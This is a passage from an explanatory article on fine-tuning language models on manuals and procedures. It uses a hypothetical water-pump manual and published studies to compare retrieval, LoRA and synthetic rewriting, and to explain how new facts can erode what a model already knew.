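# Fine-tuning language models on manuals and procedures: what it does to fabricated answers, and what it leaves unsolved

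## Fabricated answers about procedures, and what fine-tuning changes in a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the words so far. Many organisations want these models to answer questions about their own equipment. A general-purpose model often does this badly because the organisation's manuals made up little or none of its training data. One remedy is fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. An example from the carmaker BMW is *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026), which used the model GPT-4o to write question-and-answer pairs from 2,168 sections of car user manuals. The researchers trained several models on 13,936 of these pairs and kept 1,417 for testing.

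Organisations that fine-tune language models on manuals and procedures usually hope to get rid of fabricated answers, which most of the literature calls hallucinations. These are fluent, specific answers that neither the manual nor the facts support. Their fluency is a large part of the problem, because an answer that gives the wrong bolt torque is as well written as one that gives the right torque.

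### An example manual and the errors a model can make with it

Suppose a manufacturer issues a twelve-page manual for a small water pump. Page 4 gives the tightening torque, or twisting force, for the casing bolts as 45 newton metres (Nm). Page 7 sets out the isolation procedure, which makes the pump safe to open. Before loosening any casing bolt, the fitter must stop the motor, lock off the electrical supply, close the valves on both sides, open the drain, and check that the pressure gauge reads zero. Page 9 explains how to replace the gasket under the casing cover but doesn't mention isolation or torque. A year later the manufacturer switches to a softer gasket and issues Revision B, which changes only the torque on page 4, to 38 Nm.

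If a model gives the torque as 52 Nm, it has fabricated the answer, since no edition contains that figure. Other wrong answers have different causes and need different remedies. A model that learned the first edition and still gives 45 Nm after Revision B is out of date, though it has reproduced its training text correctly. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) classes this type of error as a failure of factuality, not as a hallucination. In its example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, which is wrong after Paris 2024 but agrees with its training data.

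A model can also leave something out. If it lists the isolation steps without the gauge check, the answer is dangerous even though every sentence in it is true. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, scores omissions on a separate scale for this reason.

An answer can also be unfaithful to a text supplied with the question, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination. For example, someone pastes Revision B into the model's input and asks for the torque, and the model answers 45 Nm, which is not the figure in Revision B. An intrinsic hallucination can still be true. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If the model is asked where the Games took place according to the document and answers Paris, the answer is true but unfaithful to the document.

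*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that all such definitions rest on the same few choices. The tester chooses a reference source that settles what is true, how much of that source the model can see, and which source wins when two disagree. An answer is then a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that is false by that standard. The 45 Nm figure is true according to the first edition and false according to Revision B, so whether this outdated answer counts as a hallucination depends on which edition the tester uses as the reference.

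The scheme also has a third verdict, "unknown", for claims that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts, and Liu and colleagues do not treat these as hallucinations. This is a serious gap for manuals. If a model invents a torque for a bolt that the manual never mentions, a tester whose only reference is the manual has to mark the claim "unknown", even though it is fabricated.

Some studies of fine-tuning define hallucination much more narrowly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, count only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before the training. That is a sensible way to measure damage, but it leaves out every fabricated answer about the pump, because the model could not answer those questions correctly before the training. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence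 in LLMs?* (2026) makes the broader point that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. A report that a method cuts hallucinations by 40% therefore means little unless readers know which errors were counted.

An answer can also be partly fabricated. Porwal, S and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, sorted a fine-tuned model's answers into wrong, correct, and correct with extra details, which they define as relevant but unnecessary. In an answer about a pump, extra details might instead be irrelevant or harmful. For example, "38 Nm, with a little grease on the threads" gives the right torque but adds an instruction that isn't in the manual, and grease changes how far a given torque stretches a bolt.

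### Four kinds of question

How likely a model is to fabricate an answer depends heavily on the kind of question, and four kinds matter for manuals. A *stated* question has its answer in one place in the manual. A *combined* question can be answered only by putting several passages together. An *uncovered* question sounds like one the manual answers, but isn't. The right answer to a *state-dependent* question depends on the condition of the equipment at that moment.

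| Kind | Question about the pump | Sound answer under Revision B | Fabricated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | What torque do the casing bolts need? | 38 Nm (page 4) | 52 Nm |
| Combined | What does a gasket change involve, start to finish? | Isolate (page 7), change the gasket (page 9), tighten to 38 Nm (page 4) | The same, plus a two-minute dry run "to seat the gasket" |
| Uncovered | What torque do the bolts holding the pump to the floor need? | The manual gives no figure | 60 Nm |
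| State-dependent | Can I loosen the casing bolts now? | Only if all five isolation steps are complete; someone has to check the gauge | Yes, the pump is isolated and the pressure is zero |

Published tests cover these kinds of question unevenly. The BMW questions each came from a single manual section, so most are stated questions, and Sturm and colleagues explicitly excluded questions that their material could not answer. Porwal and colleagues tried combined questions by giving GPT-4 two existing question-answer pairs about a software library and having it write a new question that needed both. The closest parallel for uncovered questions is *Agri-Query* (2025), which tests models on the 165-page manual of a fertiliser spreader with 108 questions, half of which the manual does not answer.

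Tests built on manuals rarely include questions whose answers depend on the current state of a system. Liu and colleagues describe an equivalent case from web browsing. A user tells a program to press the "Submit" button on a payment form that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, and the program says it will click "Submit". A fixed list of right answers would not catch this error, because the right answer depends on what is on the page at that moment.

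### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words, where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

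The program running the model can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the random draw more likely to pick the most probable token. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.95. Lowering the temperature, which people sometimes do in the hope of more reliable answers, makes answers more repeatable but doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. If the top candidate is a wrong torque, the model will give that wrong torque more consistently.

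A model that was never trained on a pump's manual can still complete the sentence "Tighten the casing bolts to". Its training data contains many similar sentences about other machines, so it spreads its probability over plausible figures such as 40, 45, 50 and 60, and outputs one of them. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) traces hallucination first of all to the training objective, which rewards a plausible continuation whether or not it is true. Jurafsky and Martin likewise note that the basic training algorithms have no way to enforce truth.

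### Fine-tuning, LoRA and continued pre-training

What a model can state with no document in front of it, its parametric knowledge, depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it that determine the probabilities. Fine-tuning changes those numbers. In the most common form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training example consists of a prompt and a given answer, and the model learns to reproduce the answer. For each token of the answer, the training software takes the probability that the model assigned to it, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer, and computes the negative logarithm. The sum of these is the loss:

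loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer. The software then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this for thousands of examples. When the data come as prompts and answers, Hugging Face's open-source *SFT Trainer* by default counts only the answer's tokens in the loss, so the model isn't trained to produce the prompts.

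Suppose "45" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.05 before training. Its share of the loss is then 3.0, using natural logarithms. At this level, "learning the torque" only means raising that probability. If training raises it to 0.9, the token's share of the loss falls to about 0.1, and the model will usually answer 45.

The formula gives the torque no more weight than any other token. If a model still gives the correct torque a probability of only 0.05 in a forty-token answer, but gives each of the other thirty-nine tokens 0.95, the average loss is only about 0.12. An engineer watching the average fall can tell that the model has learned the manual's phrasing, but not whether it has learned the torque.

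In full fine-tuning, every weight in the model can change. This takes a lot of memory. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, needed about 65 gigabytes to fine-tune a model of 1.7 billion weights, which is small by current standards. A cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. *StatLLaMA* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the change to a weight matrix is the product of two narrow ones:

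ΔW = BA

An original matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows (a "rank" of eight), together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Porwal and colleagues used a memory-saving variant and trained 1.16% of their model's parameters.

Researchers disagree about whether such a small change can hold the contents of a manual, but LoRA can evidently store facts if the rank is high enough. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on a model of about a billion weights, using questions about matters before and after the model's original training cutoff. LoRA was slightly behind full fine-tuning at the lowest ranks, and matched or slightly beat it at higher ranks. The developers of *Soro* (2026), a chatbot for the Tajik language, chose ranks of 64 and 128 on similar grounds, reasoning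 that new knowledge requires larger changes to the weights than new habits do. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which works with industrial technical reports, uses full fine-tuning because it asserts that LoRA adjusts a model's behaviour and cannot affect its knowledge, which is too strong a claim. Still, an organisation that uses a low-rank recipe meant for adjusting a chatbot's style may well find that the model has learned little of its manual.

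According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), models tuned with LoRA stay closer to what they originally learned but fit the new data less tightly than fully fine-tuned models.

Continued pre-training differs in the data it uses. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across enormous amounts of ordinary text. Continued pre-training does the same with new documents. The model trains on every token of the manual's running text, with no questions or answers. LoRA determines which weights change, while continued pre-training refers to the training data, so the two can be combined, although people often present them as alternatives. The Soro team used both on a corpus of 1.9 billion tokens. A single manual is far smaller, and the 165-page one in *Agri-Query* has about 59,000 tokens.

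An organisation can also leave the model's weights unchanged and use retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program first splits the manual into passages and stores them. When a question arrives, it finds the passages that seem most relevant and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. In the BMW study, the program supplied five or ten passages per question, depending on the model. When Revision B comes out, someone replaces page 4 in the store, and the program retrieves the new page for the next question about torque. A model that has only been fine-tuned must answer closed-book, from its weights alone, so it keeps the old figure until someone trains it again.

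### A fact and a manner of answering

Each training example in supervised fine-tuning gives a model both a fact to learn and a way of answering to imitate. Training on the question "What torque do the casing bolts need?" and the answer "45 Nm" raises the probability that the model will answer that question with 45, a fact about the pump. It also raises the probability that the model will answer torque questions with only a number and a unit, without expressing doubt or asking for more information. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, call these "two intertwined signals". In their account, fine-tuning teaches a model when to answer, how much detail to give and how confidently to present it, whether or not it has learned the facts.

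Kaplan and colleagues distinguished learning the answer format from learning new facts. They trained a small model on 8,000 questions that it could already answer reliably and 8,000 that it could not, all simple factual questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Within the first one or two passes through the data, the model had learned the format and was answering the familiar questions almost perfectly, but it learned the new facts later.

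The researchers then trained only the attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The model got about 95% of the familiar questions right but learned only 1% of the new facts. When they instead trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, the model learned 94% of the new facts but began to miss questions it used to get right. These facts were isolated trivia, whereas the contents of a manual are much more closely related. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to sound like an expert while learning hardly any of the expert's facts.

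Suppose a model is fine-tuned on hundreds of pairs in which a question about a bolt gets an exact figure. Someone then asks about the bolts that hold the pump to the floor, which the training data doesn't cover. The model has learned to answer with a figure but has no correct one to give. Becker and colleagues argue that this sort of training rewards guessing, particularly when the training answers go beyond what the model already knew. It is less certain how much this habit contributes to fabricated answers. Kaplan and colleagues, who define errors more narrowly, attribute them mainly to interference between similar facts.

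### Why procedures are a hard case

Unlike most prose, procedures often change meaning when paraphrased. Oksanen, who works on manuals for farm machinery, gives examples of the damage a tiny change can do. A service interval of 30 hours becomes 300. A torque of 85 Nm becomes 85 N, which is no longer a torque. "Must" becomes "should", which turns a requirement into a suggestion. "Lubricate all bearings after cleaning" loses its last two words, which state the condition. Each altered sentence reads as naturally as the original, so a model that works by plausibility has little basis for telling them apart.

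A model can also give the right steps in the wrong order. Suppose it lists every step for isolating the pump but tells the fitter to open the drain before closing the valves. Each step is in the manual, so a test that checks the answer one claim at a time will pass it unless it also checks the order.

Manuals also repeat one another, because manufacturers normally write the manual for a new machine largely by reusing the manuals of related machines. Oksanen took twelve manuals from one manufacturer, trained on ten and tested on the other two. In those two, 69% and 42% of the text units matched the training manuals word for word.

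His experiment shows that this repetition can make a fine-tuned model hide errors in the text it translates. He planted single errors in translated instructions and had a small model translate them back into English, so that a reviewer could compare the result with the original. Before fine-tuning, the model reproduced 87% of the planted errors in English, excluding deleted conditions. After fine-tuning on the manufacturer's own manuals, the share fell to 67%, and for weakened obligations ("must" changed to "should") it fell from 94% to 30%. The fine-tuned model had often replaced the sentence it was given with the familiar one, even though it was instructed to translate exactly and correct nothing. A standard score of translation quality rose from 50.9 to 70.7, with nearly all the gain on text that resembled the training manuals.

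This was a translation task with a small model, and the effect may be larger or smaller when a model answers questions. But the pump example has the same structure, because page 4 of Revision B differs from the old page 4 by only one number. If the manufacturer also sells a bigger pump, page 4 of that pump's manual probably differs by one number too. In both cases, the rest of the page pushes a model trained on the first edition towards answering 45.

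## How much of a manual a model learns from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a manual usually helps a model answer questions whose answers appear in one place in the text. The gain depends largely on how the organisation turns its manual into training data. A common method is to train on several thousand short question-and-answer pairs, but this can leave a strong model's accuracy almost unchanged. Training on hundreds of rewritten versions of the same text works far better, and can bring a small model close to the accuracy it would reach if it could read the documents while answering.

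### The BMW comparison

Sturm and colleagues compared fine-tuning with retrieval on two collections of BMW documents, the car manuals and 3,456 quality-management tickets in which staff report defects. GPT-4o turned the tickets into 10,704 training questions and 2,294 test questions. The manuals address customers in ordinary language, while the tickets are full of abbreviations, part numbers and error codes. Asked to pick out unusual words, GPT-4o flagged 1% of the words in the manuals and 16% of those in the tickets.

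The models tested were GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two Llama models from Meta with 70 billion and 3 billion weights. Each model answered the test questions on the manuals in four setups: unchanged, fine-tuned, with retrieval, and with both fine-tuning and retrieval. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was correct.

Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning. On the manuals, fine-tuning made no detectable difference to GPT-4o's accuracy (p = 0.60, against a usual significance threshold of 0.05). Sturm and colleagues corrected for making many comparisons, which makes small gains harder to detect, so GPT-4o may still have improved a little.

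The smallest model, the 3-billion-weight Llama, gained more. It was less accurate than GPT-4o before either was fine-tuned, but after fine-tuning it was no longer detectably different from GPT-4o without fine-tuning. GPT-4o probably had less left to learn. BMW's customers can read these manuals, and Sturm and colleagues assume that parts of them were already in the models' original training data. For Llama models of either size, adding fine-tuning to retrieval made no detectable difference.

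Accuracy on the tickets stayed low with or without fine-tuning. By the study's estimate, using a model without fine-tuning for these questions cost more than having a person answer them alone.

The clearest effect of fine-tuning was shorter answers. On the manuals, GPT-4o's average answer fell from 166 tokens to 26, and the larger Llama's fell from 233 to 19. The reference answers averaged 15. GPT-4o had evidently learned to answer in the style of the training pairs without becoming measurably more accurate, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' distinction between learning a format and learning facts. Short answers leave less room for unsupported additions, but also for conditions, warnings and multi-step procedures. The five steps for isolating the pump, for example, wouldn't fit in 26 tokens, though a bolt torque would.

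The comparison has several weaknesses. GPT-4o wrote the questions, was itself tested on them, and marked the answers, so the marks may favour answers that resemble its own. All four models date from 2024. The set-up also favoured retrieval, because the fine-tuned models trained only on question-and-answer pairs, about six per manual section, and never on the manual's own text. If a test question asked for a fact missing from those pairs, the fine-tuned model had not been trained on it, while the retrieval program could still find the relevant section. Sturm and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly fair comparison is difficult. Their result is good evidence about fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, a common method, but weaker evidence about fine-tuning in general.

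Earlier comparisons mostly had similar results. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2023 that retrieval consistently beat further training on plain text, in subjects that included anatomy and physics. In a 2024 study of agriculture, Balaguer and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved answers, and that combining it with retrieval worked best. Both studies used models that are several generations old.

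Human experts have also compared the two methods. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AviationLLM*, fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on 9,740 expert-checked answers about flight theory and aviation rules. Aviation specialists scored its accuracy at 4.38 out of 5 without retrieval and 4.56 with it. A version trained to prefer the experts' answers over those of an untrained model scored 4.43 and 4.83, in the same order. The specialists didn't score the original model, so these figures don't show how much of the 4.38 came from the training.

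### A test of whether the model had learned the facts

A good score on test questions can overstate what a model has learned, because the questions often resemble the training questions. Porwal and colleagues studied this using documentation for Lamini, a software library for building language models. In their 2026 study, they fine-tuned the smallest version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, on 1,260 question-and-answer pairs. On the test questions, 44% of its answers were correct, 38% were correct with extra details, and 18% were wrong.

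These figures are hard to interpret on their own because the researchers didn't report a score for the model before fine-tuning, and the test questions were very close to the training questions, with an average similarity of 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. The model's answers averaged 86 words, against 48 in the reference answers, so fine-tuning doesn't always make a model brief. Porwal and colleagues attribute the extra details to the model's original training. In one of their examples, the model correctly says that users can fine-tune Lamini's models on their own data, then adds general remarks about the computing power this takes.

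In the more informative part of the study, the researchers tested the model on 39 names of functions and parameters (commands and settings that a programmer types) that were probably new to it. The purpose is clear from the name for 23 of them, such as "add_data", but not for the other 16, such as "full_balance_dataset". There were four tests in order of difficulty, and a name was used in the next test only if the model had passed the previous one on that name.

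| What the model had to do | Names that give away the purpose | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the function, given its name | 20 of 23 passed | 3 of 16 passed |
| Name the function, given a task | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick the right name from five similar ones | 1 of 9 | none left to test |
| Recognise its similarity to a function on another platform | 0 of 1 | none left to test |

The tests distinguish knowing a function from guessing what it does from its name. A model can describe "add_data" correctly from the name alone, without having learned anything from the documentation. When the name gave little help, the pass rate fell from 87% to 19%. Offering five similar names also removes most of that help, because each sounds right for the task. The model picked the correct name for one function in nine, while random guessing would have been right for about two in nine.

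Porwal and colleagues report that the model recalled 0% of the uncommonly named functions from a description of the task. That figure is based on only three functions, so the finding that 3 in 16 functions passed the description test is more reliable. The training set was also small, as they point out, and a larger model might have done better.

Manuals contain both descriptive names, such as "drain valve", and arbitrary ones, such as "V7". A model can say something sensible about a drain valve without having read the manual, but it can't guess what valve V7 does. An organisation that wants to know whether its fine-tuned model has learned the manual should therefore test it on part numbers, fault codes and figures. Questions that any experienced fitter could answer without the manual will produce a score that overstates how much of it the model has learned.

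### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

When Porwal and colleagues gave the model a task and asked for the function, they also reversed the direction in which it had to use what it knew. It had described 20 of the functions with self-explanatory names, but it could name only 9 of them from a description. This failure is closely related to the reversal curse, which *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), citing Berglund and colleagues (2023), describes as difficulty learning that B is A from text that says A is B.

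The training loss helps explain this. Suppose the list of fault codes on page 11 of the pump manual includes the line "F3: pump running dry". Training on that line raises the probability of "pump running dry" after "F3". The loss contains no term for the probability of "F3" after "pump running dry", because the manual never puts the words in that order. A fitter may then get the right answer when asking what F3 means, but an invented code when asking which code a dry pump triggers.

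This matters for manuals because people often ask questions in the reverse order of the text. A fault table lists causes by code, and a parts list gives names by number, but a fitter usually starts with a symptom or a part in their hand. The simplest remedy is to add training text that states the same facts in reverse order.

### Training on many rewritten versions of a text

Fine-tuning has produced its best results in studies that used a language model to rewrite the source text many times before training. Yang and colleagues started with 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. They tested a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the texts, which it could not see during the test. The model scored 39.5% before fine-tuning, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

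Continued pre-training on the original texts made the model slightly worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts may have harmed the model's general command of English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms for the model to learn it well. An organisation that trains a model on its manuals as they stand could see the same result.

The EntiGraph method has two steps. A language model first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then takes them two or three at a time and writes a new text about how they are related in that document. For a pump manual, the list might include the gasket, the casing bolts and the isolation procedure. The model might then write that the fitter must isolate the pump before loosening the casing bolts to replace the gasket.

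Yang and colleagues produced 455 million tokens this way, about 350 times the length of the source. After training on them, the model scored 56.2%. The untrained model scored 60.4% with retrieval, so training gave 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. Simple paraphrasing was less effective, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which reports the same experiment, notes that the benefit of each further paraphrase fell quickly.

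The team also measured fabrication directly by asking models to summarise the articles from memory and counting the false claims. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original articles made more false claims and added few important true ones. The model trained on the rewritten texts added more important true claims, with only a small rise in false ones. Rewriting the texts therefore reduced fabrication as well as raising test scores, but did not eliminate fabrication.

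Researchers at Meta got a larger gain by varying the rewriting more. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model proposes ways of studying a particular document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one, then applies each to the document to produce training text. The team compared this with simpler methods on obscure facts from Wikipedia articles, using an 8-billion-weight Llama model and roughly 4 billion generated words per rewriting method. Before this training, the model answered 7% of the questions correctly. Training repeatedly on the original articles raised this to 16%, on paraphrases to 26%, on generated questions and answers to 48%, and on Active Reading text to 66%.

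The same untrained model also scored 66% when given the right article, so the trained model did about as well as that model did with the source. But an untuned 8-billion-weight model is poor at answering from a text, and a larger, instruction-trained model scored 91% with the article. The trained model had also probably seen these facts before, because Wikipedia was part of its original training. It would not have seen a company's internal procedures.

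In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the strongest case so far for answering from memory. They trained models on equal amounts of generated documents and generated questions, and focused each generated document on a particular question so that the documents covered more topics. Two 8-billion-weight models, each trained this way on three collections of documents, beat retrieval in five of the six comparisons. The table compares some of these results with the earlier ones.

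| Test | No training, no documents | Trained, no documents | Documents, no training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: articles and short books | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% | 62.6% |
| Lin and colleagues: obscure Wikipedia facts | 7.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% | not tested |
| Lin and colleagues: company financial reports | 6.0% | 26.8% | 44.4% | not tested |
| Han and colleagues: articles and short books (Llama) | not given | 68.2% | 65.3% | 69.7% |
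| Han and colleagues: medical records (Llama) | not given | 71.2% | 70.0% | 80.3% |
| Han and colleagues: company financial reports (Qwen) | not given | 55.5% | 58.8% | 60.2% |

Lin and colleagues supplied the right document directly, while the other two teams used retrieval. The rows also differ in their questions and models, so comparisons only make sense within a row. Even the best-scoring closed-book models got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. The questions about articles and medical records were multiple choice, so the model only had to recognise the right answer, whereas a fitter who asks for a torque gives it no options.

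Han and colleagues' trained models did better still with retrieval, beating retrieval alone by as much as ten percentage points. In the BMW study, fine-tuning the Llama models gave no detectable improvement over retrieval alone. The training data may explain the difference. Han and colleagues found that training on answers without explanations gave poor accuracy, and BMW's reference answers averaged only 15 tokens. BMW's models also had no running text to learn from. Richer training data might have worked better, though nobody has tried it on those manuals.

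### Why varied wording helps

A model that sees only the sentence "Tighten the casing bolts to 45 Nm" can lower its loss by linking 45 to that exact wording. That link may not help when a user asks how tight the bolts on the pump cover should be, because the question uses different words. If a hundred training sentences each state the fact differently, they share little except the bolts and the figure, so the model can predict the figure well across all of them only by linking it to the bolts.

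Lin and colleagues checked whether the simpler methods did worse only because they left facts out. They searched the generated texts for the answers to 100 test questions. The generated questions and answers covered these facts most completely, but the model learned less from them than from the Active Reading texts, which overlapped much less in wording. This is a correlation across a handful of methods, but it suggests that including every fact in the training data isn't enough.

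The number of versions also matters. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, rewrote 200 Wikipedia passages using seven fixed instructions, such as to produce a mind map, a case study or a teacher's explanation. Their model answered 58.2% of the questions correctly from memory with five rewrites per passage, and 70.7% with 27. The method in *KItCAT* (2026) varies the text with less work by corrupting part of what the model reads during training, which presumably makes it harder to rely on exact wording. This partly replaces paraphrasing, though combining the two gave the best accuracy.

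Rewriting can also join facts that the source keeps apart. Yang and colleagues describe this with a deliberately simple calculation. Treat a document as a set of items, some of which the text connects directly, and assume that a model learns only the connections that its training text spells out. If the document connects A with B and B with C, the model learns those two connections but not the one between A and C. Each new text picks two items at random and, if a chain of connections leads from one to the other, spells out the connection between them. After t new texts, the share of all pairs that the model knows is roughly

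share known ≈ p + C × [1 − Σₖ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

Here p is the share of pairs that the original document connects directly, and C is the most that rewriting can add. Some pairs are easier to cover than others, so the formula sorts them into groups. μₖ is group k's share of the pairs, and aₖ is the chance that a single new text covers a given pair in that group. If aₖ is 1 in 1,000, the chance that a pair is still missing is 37% after 1,000 texts but less than 1% after 5,000. Accuracy therefore rises quickly at first and then levels off. A curve of this shape closely fits the scores that Yang and colleagues measured.

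The limit C depends on the source document. If no chain of statements in it links two items, rewriting it won't connect them unless the rewriting model makes something up.

### What the rewriting costs

Training on this much text costs less than its volume might lead one to expect. Han and colleagues estimate that their most expensive run, with 700 million generated tokens, needed about 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. They assume that the chip runs at full speed with no overhead, so a real run would take longer, but many organisations could still afford it. Larger models need less text. To match retrieval, they estimate that a model with 14 billion weights needs to train on 102 times as much text as the source contains, one with 8 billion on 142 times as much, and one with 1.7 billion on 813 times as much.

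Checking the text is a bigger problem. For the 165-page manual in *Agri-Query*, text 142 times as long as the original would run to more than 8 million tokens, or about 23,000 pages, which nobody is going to proofread. Yang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both constrain the rewriting model to the source text to limit fabrication, but they test on articles, stories and encyclopedia passages, where a loose paraphrase does little harm. In a procedure, as Oksanen's examples show, replacing "must" with "should" changes the instruction.

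Random errors in the rewritten texts are probably less dangerous than systematic ones, because correct versions of the same sentence will outnumber them. If the rewriting model regularly replaces an unusual torque value with a more familiar one, or drops the gauge check whenever it summarises the isolation procedure, the training data will repeat the error hundreds of times. Software could compare every figure, unit and "must" in the new texts with the manual, but checking the order of steps or spotting a missing condition is harder to automate.

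Han and colleagues also found in early tests that accuracy fell when the generated texts didn't name their source document. A manufacturer with several similar pumps would need to put the pump model and revision on every training text, so that the fine-tuned model has some way to tell which torque belongs to which pump.

A method that works on a few manuals may not work on a whole catalogue. When Lin and colleagues added four times and then sixteen times as many Wikipedia articles to their training set, accuracy on the original questions dropped sharply. They recovered it by changing the training settings, mixing in large amounts of general text and training for up to forty times as many steps. Some of the weaker versions gave plausible wrong answers. Asked who won a certain award in 2010, one version named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year according to the same article.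 A model trained on a full catalogue could similarly give the torque for a neighbouring bolt.

### Which of the four kinds of question improve

Fine-tuning helps most with questions whose answers the manual states directly, and nearly all the evidence above concerns these questions. The gain is largest when the model could answer few of them before training and the training text states each fact in many wordings and in both directions ("A is B" and "B is A"). It is smallest for arbitrary names and codes that appear only a few times.

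Fine-tuning also improves answers to combined questions, but less reliably. The best indication comes from tests on company financial reports, where some questions ask for one fact in a report and others need reasoning about several facts. After training with one version of Active Reading, Lin and colleagues' model answered 66% of the fact-finding questions, compared with 85% when it had the documents. On the full set, it answered 27%, compared with 44%. The trained model therefore reached about four-fifths of its score with the documents on fact-finding questions, but only about three-fifths on the full set.

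The other evidence on combined questions is weaker. Porwal and colleagues wrote 38 of them, and the model got 24% wrong, compared with 18% of the ordinary test questions. With so few questions, that is a difference of only about two answers, and the researchers built the combined questions from ones that closely resembled the training data. Tang and colleagues tested questions that draw on several articles, and their method clearly outperformed two other rewriting methods, which suggests that the choice of training text matters for such questions.

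When the answer to a question is spread across several pages of a manual, an organisation can write out the whole answer and include it in the training text. For example, if the text includes the complete procedure for changing a pump's gasket, from isolating the pump to tightening the bolts, the model no longer has to combine steps from pages 4, 7 and 9. This works for tasks that someone has thought of in advance.

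None of these studies set out to test questions the manual doesn't answer, and nothing in their methods should help with them. The manual gives no torque for the bolts that hold the pump to the floor, so rewriting it faithfully can't produce one. Fine-tuning may encourage the model to answer anyway. When Porwal and colleagues asked whether Lamini could process audio and video, the fine-tuned model replied that Lamini could do so effectively. According to the reference answer, Lamini isn't designed to process video and might need additional tools.

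Training can supply only the written part of the answer to a state-dependent question. A fine-tuned model may learn that a fitter must complete all five isolation steps before loosening a casing bolt, because page 7 lists them. But it can't learn the current pressure gauge reading this way, because that isn't in any manual or any rewrite of one.

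## How learning new facts damages facts the model already had

A model that learns new facts through fine-tuning can start giving wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Before training, for example, it might correctly answer that running a pump dry can ruin the shaft seal. After training on a manual that never mentions seals, it might get this wrong. An organisation can easily miss this damage because its test questions will normally come from the manual.

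### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Much of the later work builds on the experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). They first had to find out which facts were new to their model, Google's PaLM 2-S. Using a method called SliCK (sampling-based categorisation of knowledge), they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded one answer generated by always taking the most probable token and 16 answers drawn at random. They used these 170 answers to place the question in one of four categories.

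| Category | Most probable answer | Randomly drawn answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right every time | Not used | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right for some sets of examples | Not used | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of facts the model didn't know. The questions were simple, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. None of the test questions appeared in the training data, so the model had to answer them from what it already knew.

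The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the rest. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all of them were unknown, it dropped from 37.5% to 25.8%, and accuracy on highly known questions fell from 96% to 56%.

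Long training was not the cause by itself. When the researchers removed the unknown facts and trained on the remainder for just as long, accuracy hardly fell. They summarised the pattern with a fitted equation:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set consists of unknown facts, learning them all corresponds to a fall of about four points (8.3 × 0.5), close to the observed fall.

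The damage also extended to types of questions that were not in the training data. For example, training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places could increase its errors about who founded a company, although the effect was smaller.

Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping the training early or filtering out the unknown facts. Either works well for teaching a model a style of answering, but an organisation that trains a model on its manual does so to teach it those unknown facts.

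### The fall in accuracy during training

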